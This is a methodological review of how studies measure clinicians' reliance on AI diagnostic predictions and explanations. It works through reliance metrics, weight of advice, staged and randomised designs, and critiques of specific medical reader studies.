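Measures with similar names can also have different denominators. *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI assistance corrected 35.4% to 47.2% of the diagnoses that individual endocrinologists had first got wrong. The denominator includes all initially wrong diagnoses, even those where the AI was also wrong and was unlikely to help, so RAIR for the same physicians would be higher.

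RSR usually has a small denominator because useful AI errors are rare. The denominator was 34 observations in the lung trial and 48 in the dermatology study, and many studies are smaller. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, examined 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations from working AI systems. The studies had 34.5 participants on average, but 21 of the purely quantitative ones, about half, had 16 or fewer. If 16 physicians each answered 16 questions and relevant disagreements were as common as in the dermatology study, RSR would be calculated from about 17 decisions, and changing one answer would move it by about 6 percentage points.

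Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues also note that most evaluations of explainable AI focus on understanding, trust and performance. These are worth measuring, but none of them can be used to tell whether a clinician copied the AI's diagnosis.

### Citations that seemed to support the answer

In the dermatology study, Chanda and colleagues calculated RAIR and RSR separately according to whether the physician thought at least one citation supported the language model's answer. RAIR was 34.0% (17 of 50 decisions) when the physician saw no support and 76.9% (93 of 121) when the physician saw support. As already described, RSR was 92.0% without perceived support and 34.8% with it.

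Good switches (77% against 34%) and bad switches (65% against 8%) were both more common when physicians perceived support. The gap between the two rates was narrower with perceived support (12 points) than without it (26 points). If the citations caused this, they made physicians more compliant and somewhat less discerning.

The researchers did not randomise the citations, so the study can't establish that the citations influenced physicians. As the previous section noted, physicians who were already inclined to accept an answer may have been readier to see support for it. That alone would raise RAIR and lower RSR, even if the citations had no influence. The researchers tried to limit this by telling physicians, above every rating, to judge the support separately from whether they believed the answer, but people probably can't fully separate the two.

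The two groups of decisions also involved different questions. By majority vote of the physicians, the model was right on 92.9% of the questions where a citation supported its answer and on 65.8% of those where none did. Questions with a well-supported wrong answer may be especially likely to mislead physicians, with or without citations. The reliance percentages are therefore good evidence that perceived support predicts reliance, but weak evidence about what would happen if a hospital added or removed the citations. To test this, Chanda and colleagues propose pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support them, passages that only share their topic, passages that contradict them, and no passages at all.

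A further problem with every human-first study is that physicians who answer twice get a second chance to think, and some might improve without any AI. The eight paths allow a partial check. In the 44 decisions where both the physician and the model were wrong at first, no physician ended up with the right answer. Reconsidering seems to have helped little by itself, although the model's wrong suggestion may have kept some physicians from correcting their answers. A group that reconsiders its answers without seeing any AI output would show how much reconsidering helps on its own.

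### Weight of advice and tumour-cell estimates

Some clinical judgements are numbers, such as a drug dose or a percentage, and a clinician can move part of the way towards the AI. For these, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates that 30% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells. The AI estimates 50%, and she revises her estimate to 45%. Her weight of advice is (45 − 30) ÷ (50 − 30) = 0.75. A value of 0 would mean she ignored the AI, and a value of 1 would mean she adopted its estimate.

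If her first estimate had also been 50%, the denominator would be zero and the measure undefined. Researchers must drop such cases, which may be the ones where an explanation reassured her or made her doubt a sound judgement. The measure can also mislead when her first estimate is close to the AI's. If she starts at 48% and ends at 53% while the AI's figure is 50%, her weight of advice is 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5, even though this small adjustment may have had nothing to do with the AI. Moving away from the advice gives a negative value. Many researchers trim all values to between 0 and 1, which limits the effect of extreme values on the averages but removes evidence of distrust.

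Like agreement, the measure does not depend on who was right. A weight of 0.75 is good judgement if the true figure is 46% but a serious mistake if it is 28%. A high weight is also not a sign of bias in itself, since averaging two independent estimates is often better than relying on one.

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, applied a version of this measure to 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. In each round, they judged half of the images under a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real model that did well on about half the images and badly on the rest. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) analysed the same data further in *Stuck on Suggestions*. The AI panel also showed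 example images and marked the detected cells, so the results reflect the combined effect of the prediction and the explanation.

To keep the measure between 0 and 1, the researchers divided the distance an expert's estimate moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still remaining to the AI's figure. The measure is undefined only if the expert's first estimate, the final estimate and the AI's figure are all identical. The average was 0.51, which the researchers interpret as moderate anchoring on the AI, meaning that its figure pulled the experts' estimates towards it.

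This version solves one problem but ignores the direction of the change. A pathologist who starts at 30%, sees an AI figure of 50% and drops to 20% scores 10 ÷ (10 + 30) = 0.25, as though she had moved a quarter of the way towards the advice. If she starts at the AI's figure and moves away from it, she scores 0.5. Because the two estimates were two weeks apart, ordinary inconsistency would also produce scores well above zero in people who ignored the AI.

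A second analysis by Rosbach and colleagues does take direction into account. It models the final estimate as a weighted mix of the expert's unaided estimate (weight 0.55) and the AI's figure (0.44). This is better evidence, but 0.44 probably overstates the AI's influence. The AI's figure and the expert's second look at the image both depend on the number of tumour cells, so the AI's figure would help predict the final estimate even if the expert had never seen that figure. Two findings suggest that at least some of the influence was real. The weight on the AI rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it, and it remained positive, though smaller, where the AI was further from the truth than the expert had been alone.

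Rosbach and colleagues used a stricter definition for automation bias itself, taken from an earlier review. They counted only a "negative consultation", in which a clinician who was right without the AI changes to a wrong answer after the AI gives wrong advice. This is the path labelled "harm" in the table above. The definition excludes clinicians who would have been wrong anyway.

The researchers counted an estimate as right if it and the true value fell on the same side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for a common DNA test. Of the 560 assisted estimates, 38 (about 7%) were negative consultations and 29 were positive ones, in which the AI corrected a mistake, so by this count the AI did more harm than good. But the experts' average distance from the true percentage fell with the AI, from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with it.

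Both results can be true because a change counts only if it crosses the 25% threshold, whatever its size. A shift from 24% to 26% towards a wrong AI figure is a negative consultation if the true value is 20%. A shift from 30% to 65% is not one if the true value is 28%, because all the figures are above 25%. The first shift matters if the only question is whether to run the DNA test, but the second is a much larger estimation error.

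Rosbach and colleagues take the fact that 7% lies within the 6% to 11% found in other medical specialties as a sign that automation bias is robust across clinical settings. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the rate depends on how often the AI is wrong while the clinician is right. Harmful changes made up 0.2% of all decisions in the lung trial and 2.3% in the dermatology study, but 35% in both when only the decisions where such harm was possible are counted. The close match is probably a coincidence, since it rests on only 34 and 48 decisions, but it shows how clinicians using an accurate AI can look resistant to bias when they have merely had few occasions to show it.

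### A before-and-after test within each trial

When the unaided reading takes place in a separate session, some changes between the two readings have nothing to do with the AI. In 20 observations in the lung trial, pathologists were right alone but wrong when shown a correct label, so the AI did not suggest those errors. People judge the same slide differently on different days, and this must also explain some of the 473 corrections and 12 harmful changes. Half of the pathologists also did the unaided reading second, so they gave their "first answer" four weeks after the assisted one.

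In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) removed this source of noise by recording diagnoses before and after the AI's output within a single trial. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students judged 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis. In the AI session, they ticked the features they could see, gave a yes-or-no diagnosis and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's prediction, a confidence score and a heatmap, and gave a final diagnosis. The students also judged the same images without AI in another session 28 days earlier or later.

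Within the AI session, 184 answers changed from wrong to right and 59 from right to wrong, a gain of 4.9 percentage points. If the AI had no effect on accuracy, the two kinds of change would be about equally common, and a difference this large would very rarely arise by chance (p < 0.001). Day-to-day variation can't explain the gain, since only moments separated the two answers. But the prediction and the heatmap appeared together, so the gain reflects their combined effect. To separate their effects, researchers need to collect a third answer after showing the explanation on its own.

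The experiment also showed that any measure that sorts answers into right and wrong depends on the labels used as the standard. The students' 4.9-point gain was measured against labels from the public database that supplied the X-rays, and the AI had been trained on the same database. Baltay and colleagues had one radiologist and two radiology residents grade the images independently. This panel judged 23 of the 50 images to be indeterminate. On the other 27, the students made 61 helpful changes and 40 harmful ones in the AI session by the panel's grades, a gain of 1.5 points. Most of the original gain had come from the indeterminate images.

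The new grades reversed how some of the students' answers were classified. The panel saw osteoarthritis in five knees that the database listed as healthy. The AI had predicted osteoarthritis in three of these, so 101 final answers that agreed with it changed from over-reliance to appropriate reliance. It had predicted that the other two were healthy, and 51 answers changed in the opposite direction. Neither standard is clearly better, since the panel members often disagreed before they conferred. All of this uncertainty carries over to RAIR and RSR, because changing a label can move a case from one measure's denominator to the other's.

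### What asking first may do to the decision

Recording a diagnosis first may change how the clinician treats the AI. Once she has written down "benign", she may defend that answer or anchor on it when she considers the AI's. In ordinary practice, the software's marks may already be on the scan when she opens it. A human-first study could therefore find a lower RAIR, a higher RSR and less copying than would occur with the same software in a hospital.

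Asking clinicians to record their own diagnosis first may change how much they rely on the AI. In studies where people typically give an estimate, receive advice and then revise, they move only about 30% of the way towards the advice on average, according to work cited by Rosbach and colleagues. Moving halfway would usually be sensible. Designers also require an independent first decision to counter automation bias, hoping it will make users think before they accept a suggestion. If this works, a study that uses the same step to measure reliance is measuring clinicians whose automation bias has already been reduced.

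In the experiment by Baltay and colleagues, students in the AI session were 60.4% accurate by the database labels before they saw the AI's output, the same as in the session without AI. Ticking features and committing to an answer therefore did not make the first diagnosis more or less accurate. The experiment could not show whether doing so made the students less willing to change it afterwards, because no group saw the AI's output first.

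Huang and colleagues compared the two orders by testing a language-model system on 82 difficult endocrinology cases. Five junior specialists diagnosed each case alone and then revised their diagnoses after reading the system's output. Three other junior specialists and three residents had the output from the beginning. Contrary to the expected drawback of committing first, the physicians who did so ended up closer to the AI. Their results correlated with the system's at 0.72 to 0.88, compared with 0.29 to 0.60 for the specialists who saw the output from the start and 0.39 to 0.75 for the residents. Accuracy was similar in the two arrangements, at roughly 45% to 62% for individual physicians.

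Huang and colleagues suggest that physicians shift strongly towards advice that arrives late. This is plausible, since the AI's output is the only new information in the second round, and asking people to review a diagnosis may encourage them to change it. But the two groups were tiny and contained different people, and only one included residents, so the correlations could as easily reflect who was in each group as the order of events. A dermatology comparison of human-first and AI-first reading, described under "Randomising who sees an explanation", gives stronger evidence.

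A separate unaided session avoids the problem of commitment, because clinicians have no fresh diagnosis to defend when they see the AI's output. However, it introduces the day-to-day variation that affected the lung and tumour-cell results, and clinicians may remember the cases. Researchers could instead collect first answers from a randomly chosen half of the clinicians and show the other half the AI's output immediately. If both halves reach similar final diagnoses, both when the AI is right and when it is wrong, asking for a first answer probably did little to change their reliance.

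## Showing the prediction and the explanation in separate stages

To separate the effects of a prediction and a heatmap, which Baltay and colleagues showed together, researchers can use a three-stage design. A clinician diagnoses a case alone, then after seeing the prediction, and then after seeing the explanation as well. The total effect of the AI splits into two steps:

total effect = (accuracy after prediction − accuracy alone) + (accuracy after explanation − accuracy after prediction)

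Suppose clinicians diagnose 65% of cases correctly on their own, 74% after seeing the AI's prediction and 76% after also seeing its explanation. Accuracy rises 9 points with the prediction and 2 more with the explanation. Researchers use the middle stage as the prediction-only condition and treat the last 2 points as the explanation effect. That is correct only if nothing except the explanation changed between the last two stages.

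Many reader studies have no stage in which readers see the AI's prediction without its explanation. In *From routine full-spine radiographs to decision-oriented Risser stratification*, readers judged skeletal maturity without AI and then, at least a week later, with the AI's classification and a heatmap together. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, radiologists interpreted brain MRI reports without AI and, six weeks later, with a language model's diagnosis and its reasoning.

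### Stages within one case and phases weeks apart

Researchers can run all three stages on one case before moving to the next. This avoids day-to-day variation, but the clinician remembers the answer she just gave and may not want to change it again.

Alternatively, a clinician can work through the whole set of cases alone, then later with predictions, and later still with explanations. The interval between phases, or washout, should give her time to forget the cases. It ranges from 24 hours to several weeks in the studies described here. Separate phases make it harder to repeat an old answer from memory, but they bring back day-to-day variation and leave time for her skill or her opinion of the AI to change.

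### The melanoma study

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations in three separate phases. The 116 clinicians who finished the study, nearly all dermatologists, judged magnified photographs of skin lesions. Each received 14 different lesions, seven melanomas and seven harmless moles, plus one repeated image.

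In the first phase, the clinicians diagnosed each lesion alone, chose the features that supported their diagnosis from a list, and marked them on the image. In the second phase, they saw the AI's diagnosis. In the third, they also saw an explanation that listed the features the AI had detected, such as black dots at the edge of the lesion, and outlined their locations on the image. At least two weeks passed between phases. The researchers used the same images in the same order each time without telling the clinicians.

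Clinicians' balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of melanomas and moles they identified correctly, was 66.2% without AI, 72.3% with the prediction and 73.2% with both the prediction and the explanation. Only the first rise was statistically significant (p = 0.34 for the second). With the explanation, 52 clinicians did better than with the prediction alone, 34 did worse and 30 did the same.

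Agreement with the AI rose from 77.1% to 79.5% when the explanation was added, a small but statistically significant increase. When the AI was wrong, agreement rose from 63% to 67.9%, but this increase was not significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9, so the explanations may have left over-reliance unchanged or made it considerably worse.

These figures look more like extra compliance than better judgement. The AI had a balanced accuracy of 81% on the test images. By the earlier formula for indiscriminate agreement, following it 2.4 points more often, whether or not it is right, would raise accuracy by about (2 × 0.81 − 1) × 2.4 = 1.5 points. The observed gain was 0.9 points. The difference is too small to prove that the explanations failed to help clinicians tell correct AI advice from incorrect, but the accuracy figures provide no evidence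 that they helped.

The paper's main positive findings are that the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12.25% and their trust in the AI's decisions by 17.52%. However, the paper's average scores imply increases of only 3% to 4%, with confidence rising from about 7.5 to 7.8 on a ten-point scale and trust from about 6.7 to 7.0. The larger percentages were probably calculated for each image and then averaged. This method counts a rise from 2 to 4 as +100% but a fall from 4 to 2 as only −50%, so scores that merely fluctuate produce an average increase.

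Besides giving reasons, the explanation described the evidence for each feature as strong or weak, which showed clinicians how certain the AI was. They did not have this information in the second phase. Their confidence was slightly higher when the AI was certain (7.82) than when it was not (7.69), although their trust was the same in both cases. Some of the change in confidence may therefore come from the displayed certainty.

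Chanda and colleagues also used the second phase to check whether the content of the explanations affected trust. Among cases where clinician and AI agreed, trust in the third phase was slightly higher when the AI's features overlapped more with those the clinician had chosen in the first phase (a correlation of 0.087). This correlation was absent in the second phase (−0.05), when clinicians couldn't see the AI's features, as expected if it came from reading the explanations. This is modest evidence that some clinicians took in what the explanations contained. However, the third-phase correlation was positive only for melanomas and slightly negative for moles. A later eye-tracking study of melanoma diagnosis appears under "Testing whether the content of the explanation matters".

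### Estimating the age of a fetus

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, applied the three-stage design to a numerical estimate. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated gestational age (how far a pregnancy has progressed) from ultrasound images of the fetal head. They judged 65 images in each stage, with at least 24 hours between stages. Sonographers normally take measurements such as head circumference, but in this study the participants had to estimate age by eye, which nobody is trained to do.

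In the second stage, participants saw the model's estimate, given as a range of about two weeks. In the third, they also saw parts of earlier images that the model had matched to parts of the new one, with heatmaps. The model's reasoning was meant to resemble that of a clinician who thinks a fetus looks like a 30-week fetus she has seen before.

| | Alone | After prediction | After explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
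| Average error (days) | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Estimates within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |

The prediction made a large difference, as one would expect from a model with an average error of 9.4 days. None of the changes from the second stage to the third was significant.

Nicolson and colleagues introduced a measure of appropriate reliance. Because an estimate in days is rarely exactly right, the measure compares the model's estimate with the clinician's instead of setting a threshold for a correct answer. Reliance is appropriate if the clinician moves closer to the model's estimate when it is better than her unaided one, or does not move closer when it is worse. For example, a clinician might first estimate 26 weeks when the true age is 30. If the model's estimate is 29, moving to 28 is appropriate.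 If the model's estimate is 20, moving to 24 is over-reliance.

This measure avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but it doesn't detect copying. A clinician who copied every model estimate would be scored as relying appropriately on every image where the model was more accurate than her first estimate. That would probably be most of the images, because the model was much more accurate than the clinicians. The measure also gives a one-day shift the same weight as a five-week shift, so ordinary inconsistency between two sessions can count as reliance.

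Individual results varied widely around the averages. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% when the explanations appeared, and another's fell from 97% to 69%. With explanations, average error fell for six of the ten participants, by up to 7.1 days, and rose for the other four, by up to 4.6 days. Participants who found the explanations more helpful tended to improve more (a correlation of −0.74 between perceived helpfulness and change in error). Nothing the researchers had recorded before the third stage predicted who would benefit.

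Two participants agreed with the model on every image in both AI stages. Because of this ceiling effect, no explanation could have increased their agreement, even if it led them to check predictions they had previously copied. One of them reported that the explanations had helped. The other did not find them useful and wrote that proof of the algorithm's accuracy would be enough explanation.

Another participant found the explanations so off-putting that they stopped revealing the model's predictions in the third stage, and their average error rose by 4.4 days. The increase may therefore come partly from working without the prediction. That is a real consequence of offering explanations, but the design assumes that participants in the third stage still see the prediction, as in the second, with an explanation added.

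The study can't quite establish that explanations help some clinicians and harm others, because no one repeated the second stage without explanations. Even without them, some clinicians would have made more errors on a repeat and others fewer. Only changes clearly larger than these would show that individuals respond differently to explanations.

### Retinopathy and radiography

In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a model that detects early diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. The model scores small patches of a retinal photograph and averages the scores into a prediction. Its explanation is a set of up to 12 boxes around the highest-scoring patches, so it shows part of the actual computation. Six ophthalmologists, including three co-authors, completed three grading tasks: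 alone, with the prediction and the model's confidence, and with the boxes as well. The researchers chose the 60 images in each task so that the model was right on 75% of them.

Accuracy was 61.1% in the first stage, 75.8% with the prediction and 78.6% with the boxes. The 2.8-point gain with the boxes was not significant overall. On images of mild disease, the hardest to detect, accuracy rose from 61.7% with the prediction to 73.3% with the boxes, but this difference wasn't significant either (p = 0.13).

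Djoumessi and colleagues separated the images by whether the model was right and found that the boxes improved accuracy only where it was right. They report this improvement as highly significant (p < 0.0001), which is hard to reconcile with an overall gain of 2.8 points. If accuracy barely changed where the model was wrong, the gain where it was right would be only about 4 points, and 270 answers per task would not normally produce such a low p-value for a gain that small. The analysis also appears to treat each doctor's 60 answers as independent, which tends to make p-values too small.

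The boxes had a clearer association with speed. The doctors took 15.2 seconds per image when working alone, 15.9 with the prediction and 11.7 with the boxes. Practice may explain some of this, but it should also have shortened the second task, and it didn't. The boxes probably did direct the doctors to the relevant spots, but we can't tell from the times whether they then inspected those spots or accepted the prediction sooner. With the boxes, decisions were also faster when the model was wrong, with no significant change in accuracy.

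Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, reversed the usual order by showing the explanation before the prediction. Their 94 participants, 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones, looked for fractures and other abnormalities on X-rays of the arm and hand. For each case, they judged the images unaided, then with a heatmap, and then with the AI's diagnosis and percentage confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the pool.

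Showing the heatmap before the prediction keeps participants from copying the AI's diagnosis, because they haven't seen it yet. But it measures the effect of a heatmap without a prediction, which may differ from the explanation effect. For example, participants may take a bright patch over the wrist as a warning until they see the AI's prediction that the wrist is normal.

Participants' average accuracy was 52.2% without AI assistance, 52.8% after they saw the heatmap and 60.6% after they saw the AI's diagnosis. On examinations with an abnormality, the heatmap reduced accuracy from about 66% to 58%, and the diagnosis then raised it to 72%. Both changes were significant. Students reported changing their minds after 23.5% of heatmaps, compared with 14.3% for qualified radiographers.

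The rise after the AI's diagnosis has another possible cause. Participants gave their first two answers on each image separately, but they gave the last on the whole examination, after seeing all its images. A fracture can be visible from one angle and hidden from another, so seeing every view may itself have improved their answers. Rainey and colleagues asked participants to look through all the images again and give a diagnosis just before revealing the AI's, but left that answer out of the analysis. Including it would have separated the effect of a further look from the effect of the AI's diagnosis.

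### Confidence without accuracy

The puzzle experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, which was not medical, shows most clearly that confidence and accuracy can change at different stages. Twenty-seven master's students chose the missing panel in patterns of abstract shapes. They answered each puzzle first alone, again after seeing an AI prediction, and again after seeing either a heatmap or a language model's written explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to about 50% with the prediction and stayed about the same after the explanation. Their confidence stayed flat after the prediction and rose after the explanation.

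| Study | Performance: after prediction, then after explanation | Confidence: after prediction, then after explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma (Chanda and colleagues) | 72.3%, 73.2% | about 7.5, 7.8 (of 10) |
| Gestational age (Nicolson and colleagues) | error of 15.7 days, 14.3 days | 3.33, 3.39 (of 5) |
| Retinopathy (Djoumessi and colleagues) | 75.8%, 78.6% | 3.7, 3.6 (of 5) |
| Puzzles (*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*) | 49.8%, 48.8% | 3.61, 3.81 (of 5) |

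None of the changes in performance was significant. Confidence rose significantly in every study except the one on retinopathy, though only slightly. Trust in the AI didn't always rise with confidence. It didn't change significantly in the gestational-age study, and it fell by 0.7 points on a five-point scale between the start and end of the radiography study.

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) found a similar gap among kidney specialists and obstetricians, who were significantly more confident with the AI system than without it, but not significantly more accurate. That comparison was between the full system and no AI, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations.

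More confidence without more accuracy could be harmful if a dermatologist who feels surer that a lesion is harmless is less likely to remove it or ask a colleague. But an explanation that made clinicians surer of their right answers and less sure of their wrong ones would be useful. In the gestational-age study, participants who found the explanations helpful gave more scores of 2 and 4 and fewer of 3, which suggests they used the explanations to tell good estimates from doubtful ones. Researchers therefore need to report confidence separately for right and wrong answers.

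### The problem of a fixed order

In the melanoma and gestational-age studies, everyone saw the explanations last. Djoumessi and colleagues describe no randomisation of their three tasks either. So the difference between the last two stages contains more than the explanation:

last difference = explanation effect + effect of doing the task once more

A clinician who repeats the task may do better because of practice or because she notices something she missed, or worse because she is tired or bored. Her reliance on the AI may also drift (see "How reliance changes over repeated cases"). The last difference can therefore be larger or smaller than the explanation's effect. An explanation that raised accuracy by 3 points would appear to do nothing if fatigue lowered it by 3 points.

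This problem especially affects confidence, because people often feel surer of a task they have done before. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that participants who did not find the explanations helpful may have become more confident simply because they were doing the task for the third time. The same could be true of the dermatologists. They had also spent the first phase choosing features from the list that the AI later used in its explanations, so they may have found those explanations easier to follow than a newcomer would. But the retinopathy study shows that familiarity doesn't always raise confidence.

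Another difficulty is that a dermatologist who recognised a lesion in the third phase might remember the diagnosis she had reached with the AI's help and repeat it without using the explanation. This is quite possible even after two weeks, because there were only 14 different lesions, always in the same order.

When all the stages take place within one case, the clinician has just committed to an answer when she sees the explanation. Among the puzzle solvers whose first answer differed from the AI's, 81.8% of those with the lowest confidence adopted its answer, compared with 35.9% of those with the highest. This difference may be sensible, since more confident people are often more accurate, but it shows how firmly some people hold their answers before they see an explanation.

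It is harder for an explanation to correct a clinician who has already adopted the AI's prediction. Suppose she writes "benign", sees that the AI predicts cancer, and changes her answer. The explanation then shows that the AI reacted to a hair lying across the lesion. She now has to go back to the answer she just gave up. In a clinic, where the prediction and the explanation usually appear together, she might never have changed it. The staged design measures whether an explanation gets clinicians to abandon a prediction they have copied. It does not measure whether the explanation would have kept them from copying it, which may be its main benefit.

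A study of sleep recordings suggests that late explanations can still work. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight professionals to mark arousals, brief disruptions of sleep that show up in brain activity. The professionals worked alone, with bare AI output, or with output that also showed the model's confidence and the signals behind each detection. They received the AI's help either from the start or as a check after finishing their own marking. When it came as a check, adding explanations improved the accuracy of individual marks by a median of about 30% over bare output. So professionals do revise finished work when an explanation gives them a reason. However, the study had only eight participants, and the researchers measured accuracy against the same clinical standard they had used to train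 the AI, which favours anyone who follows the AI. The checks also took extra time.

### Small samples and missing effects

A nonsignificant result does not show that an explanation had no effect. In the gestational-age study, for example, the average error fell by 1.4 days between the second and third stages. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the ten participants' changes listed in the paper, runs from an improvement of about 4.5 days to a worsening of about 1.7. The prediction had reduced the error by 7.8 days, so the explanation could have reduced it by more than half that amount again, or increased it.

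To show that an effect is negligible, researchers have to decide in advance the largest difference that would be unimportant, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. If clinicians varied as much as these ten did, it would take about 70 of them to estimate the average change to within one day either way. The melanoma study had more than enough people to estimate overall accuracy that precisely, but each person saw only two or three wrong predictions, so its estimate of over-reliance is still imprecise.

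The puzzle experiment had the same weakness, and the researchers advise caution about the lack of an effect. They then randomly assigned 100 new participants to five groups of 20 to solve similar puzzles. Again, neither kind of explanation significantly improved on the prediction alone, so accuracy probably didn't stall in the first experiment just because the explanation came last. But written explanations raised accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5% with verbal logic questions and a different language model, so a null result with one task and one kind of explanation is weak evidence about others.

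### Separating the explanation from the order

The most direct remedy within one case is to have some clinicians take a second look without an explanation. After all the clinicians have answered with the prediction, the researchers randomly choose half to see the explanation and ask the other half to look again and confirm or change their answer. If accuracy rises from 74% to 77% with the explanation and from 74% to 76% with only a second look, the explanation effect is 1 percentage point, not 3. Both groups should spend about the same amount of time on this stage, since otherwise the explanation may help only by slowing clinicians down.

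With separate phases, researchers can show half of the clinicians the explanations in the second phase and only the predictions in the third, and reverse the order for the rest. Practice then benefits both conditions equally. Changing only the order of the cases doesn't achieve this. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with AI marks and then, at least two weeks later, without them. The researchers shuffled the X-rays for each session, but all three radiologists still had the marks first, so any improvement through practice would have made the marks look less helpful.

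The aneurysm study described earlier, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, used a better design. The researchers randomly divided the scans into two sets. In each of two sessions, at least four weeks apart, readers had AI for one set but not the other, so both conditions occurred in both sessions. The same design would work for comparing predictions with and without explanations.

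Varying the order also creates a problem, because clinicians can't unlearn what an explanation showed them. If a radiologist has learned from heatmaps that the software reacts to surgical clips, she may distrust its predictions near clips in a later phase without heatmaps. The explanations then improve her performance in the prediction-only phase too, which shrinks their measured effect. Researchers can check for this by comparing clinicians who had the prediction-only phase first with those who had it last.

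Using new cases in each phase solves the problem of memory, because a clinician never sees the same lesion twice. The sets of cases need to match in difficulty and in how often the AI is wrong. Since no match is perfect, researchers should also rotate the sets, so that each one appears equally often with and without explanations. However, each clinician's answers with and without the explanation then come from different patients. Chance differences between cases add noise, so the study needs more cases or more clinicians to detect the same effect.

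## Randomising who sees an explanation

Memory, practice and fixed order distort the comparison much less if each clinician works with only one kind of screen. Researchers can randomly assign half of the clinicians to see each prediction with its explanation and the other half to see the prediction alone. Skill, experience and attitudes to AI then differ between the groups only by chance. Both groups do the task equally often, and the prediction-only group has not learned anything from the explanations.

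In a small trial, the groups can still differ by chance. A few unusually good radiologists in one group can produce a difference that looks like an effect of the explanation. These trials therefore need more people than a crossover, in which each clinician works under both conditions and serves as her own comparison.

### What the two groups must share

The comparison group has to see the AI's predictions. In the earlier three-stage example, comparing clinicians who saw explanations with unaided clinicians would show a gain of 11 points, but the explanation contributed only 2 of those points.

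Both groups also need the same cases, or random draws from the same pool, and the same prediction on each case. This is easy when a fixed classifier makes the prediction and the researchers leave out the heatmap for one group. It is harder with language models, because a model that reasons step by step before answering may give a different answer from one that replies at once, and the AI can then be right more often in one group than in the other.

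Suppose clinicians' accuracy is *a* where the AI is right and *b* where it is wrong. If the AI is *D* points more accurate in one group, that group's accuracy will be *D* × (*a* − *b*) points higher, even if the explanation has no effect. For clinicians who copy every AI answer, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so their accuracy rises by the full *D* points. In the worked example with 100 cases, the clinicians who saw only predictions were right on 97.5% of the cases where the AI was right and 5% of those where it was wrong, so an AI 5 points more accurate would raise their accuracy by about 4.6 points.

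The two screens should display the same confidence too. If one group reads "melanoma, 93%" and the other reads only "melanoma", the first group may be more inclined to agree with the AI because of the number rather than the explanation. Chanda and colleagues' melanoma study had a version of this problem because its explanations showed how certain the AI was.

### Radiologists and step-by-step rationales

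In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomised 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience. Each radiologist typed a diagnosis for 20 cases from the Image Challenge, a series of teaching cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images.

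Twenty-four radiologists worked without AI. The rest saw output from a 2024 version of GPT-4 in one of three formats: a plain answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step rationale that ended in a diagnosis.

| Format | Radiologists | Average length | Model's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain output | 24 | 63 words | 75% | 5.0 points |
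| List of five diagnoses | 30 | 209 words | 65% (first on the list), 80% (anywhere on it) | 2.5 points |
| Step-by-step rationale | 23 | 189 words | 80% | 12.2 points |

Physicians who saw rationales did 12.2 points better than the group without AI. They did 7.2 points better than those who saw plain output (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2, p = 0.040), which is the better comparison for measuring the effect of rationales. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians notice and correct the model's errors.

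GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote rationales and on 15 when it gave plain output. Radiologists who copied every answer without reading the reasoning would therefore have scored 5 percentage points higher with rationales. The researchers kept the first output GPT-4 produced for each case, at a setting that allows some randomness, so another run might have removed this difference or doubled it. The confidence interval accounts for chance differences between radiologists but not for variation between GPT-4 runs.

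The plain-output condition was not quite prediction-only either, because some answers contained a brief rationale, often a paraphrase of the case description. The experiment therefore partly compares long explanations with short ones, which could make the effect of having any explanation look smaller than it is.

The result is also statistically fragile. The paper reports a 7.0-point advantage over plain output (p = 0.081) after adjusting for the radiologists' experience and computer skills. It gives identical figures for another comparison in the same paragraph, so one of the two may be an error. When the researchers adjusted for decision time and the length of the outputs and answers, the advantage shrank to 2.5 points. That adjustment is hard to interpret because the rationales were three times as long as the plain output, so a regression can barely separate the effect of length from that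 of format.

### Two checks for unequal accuracy

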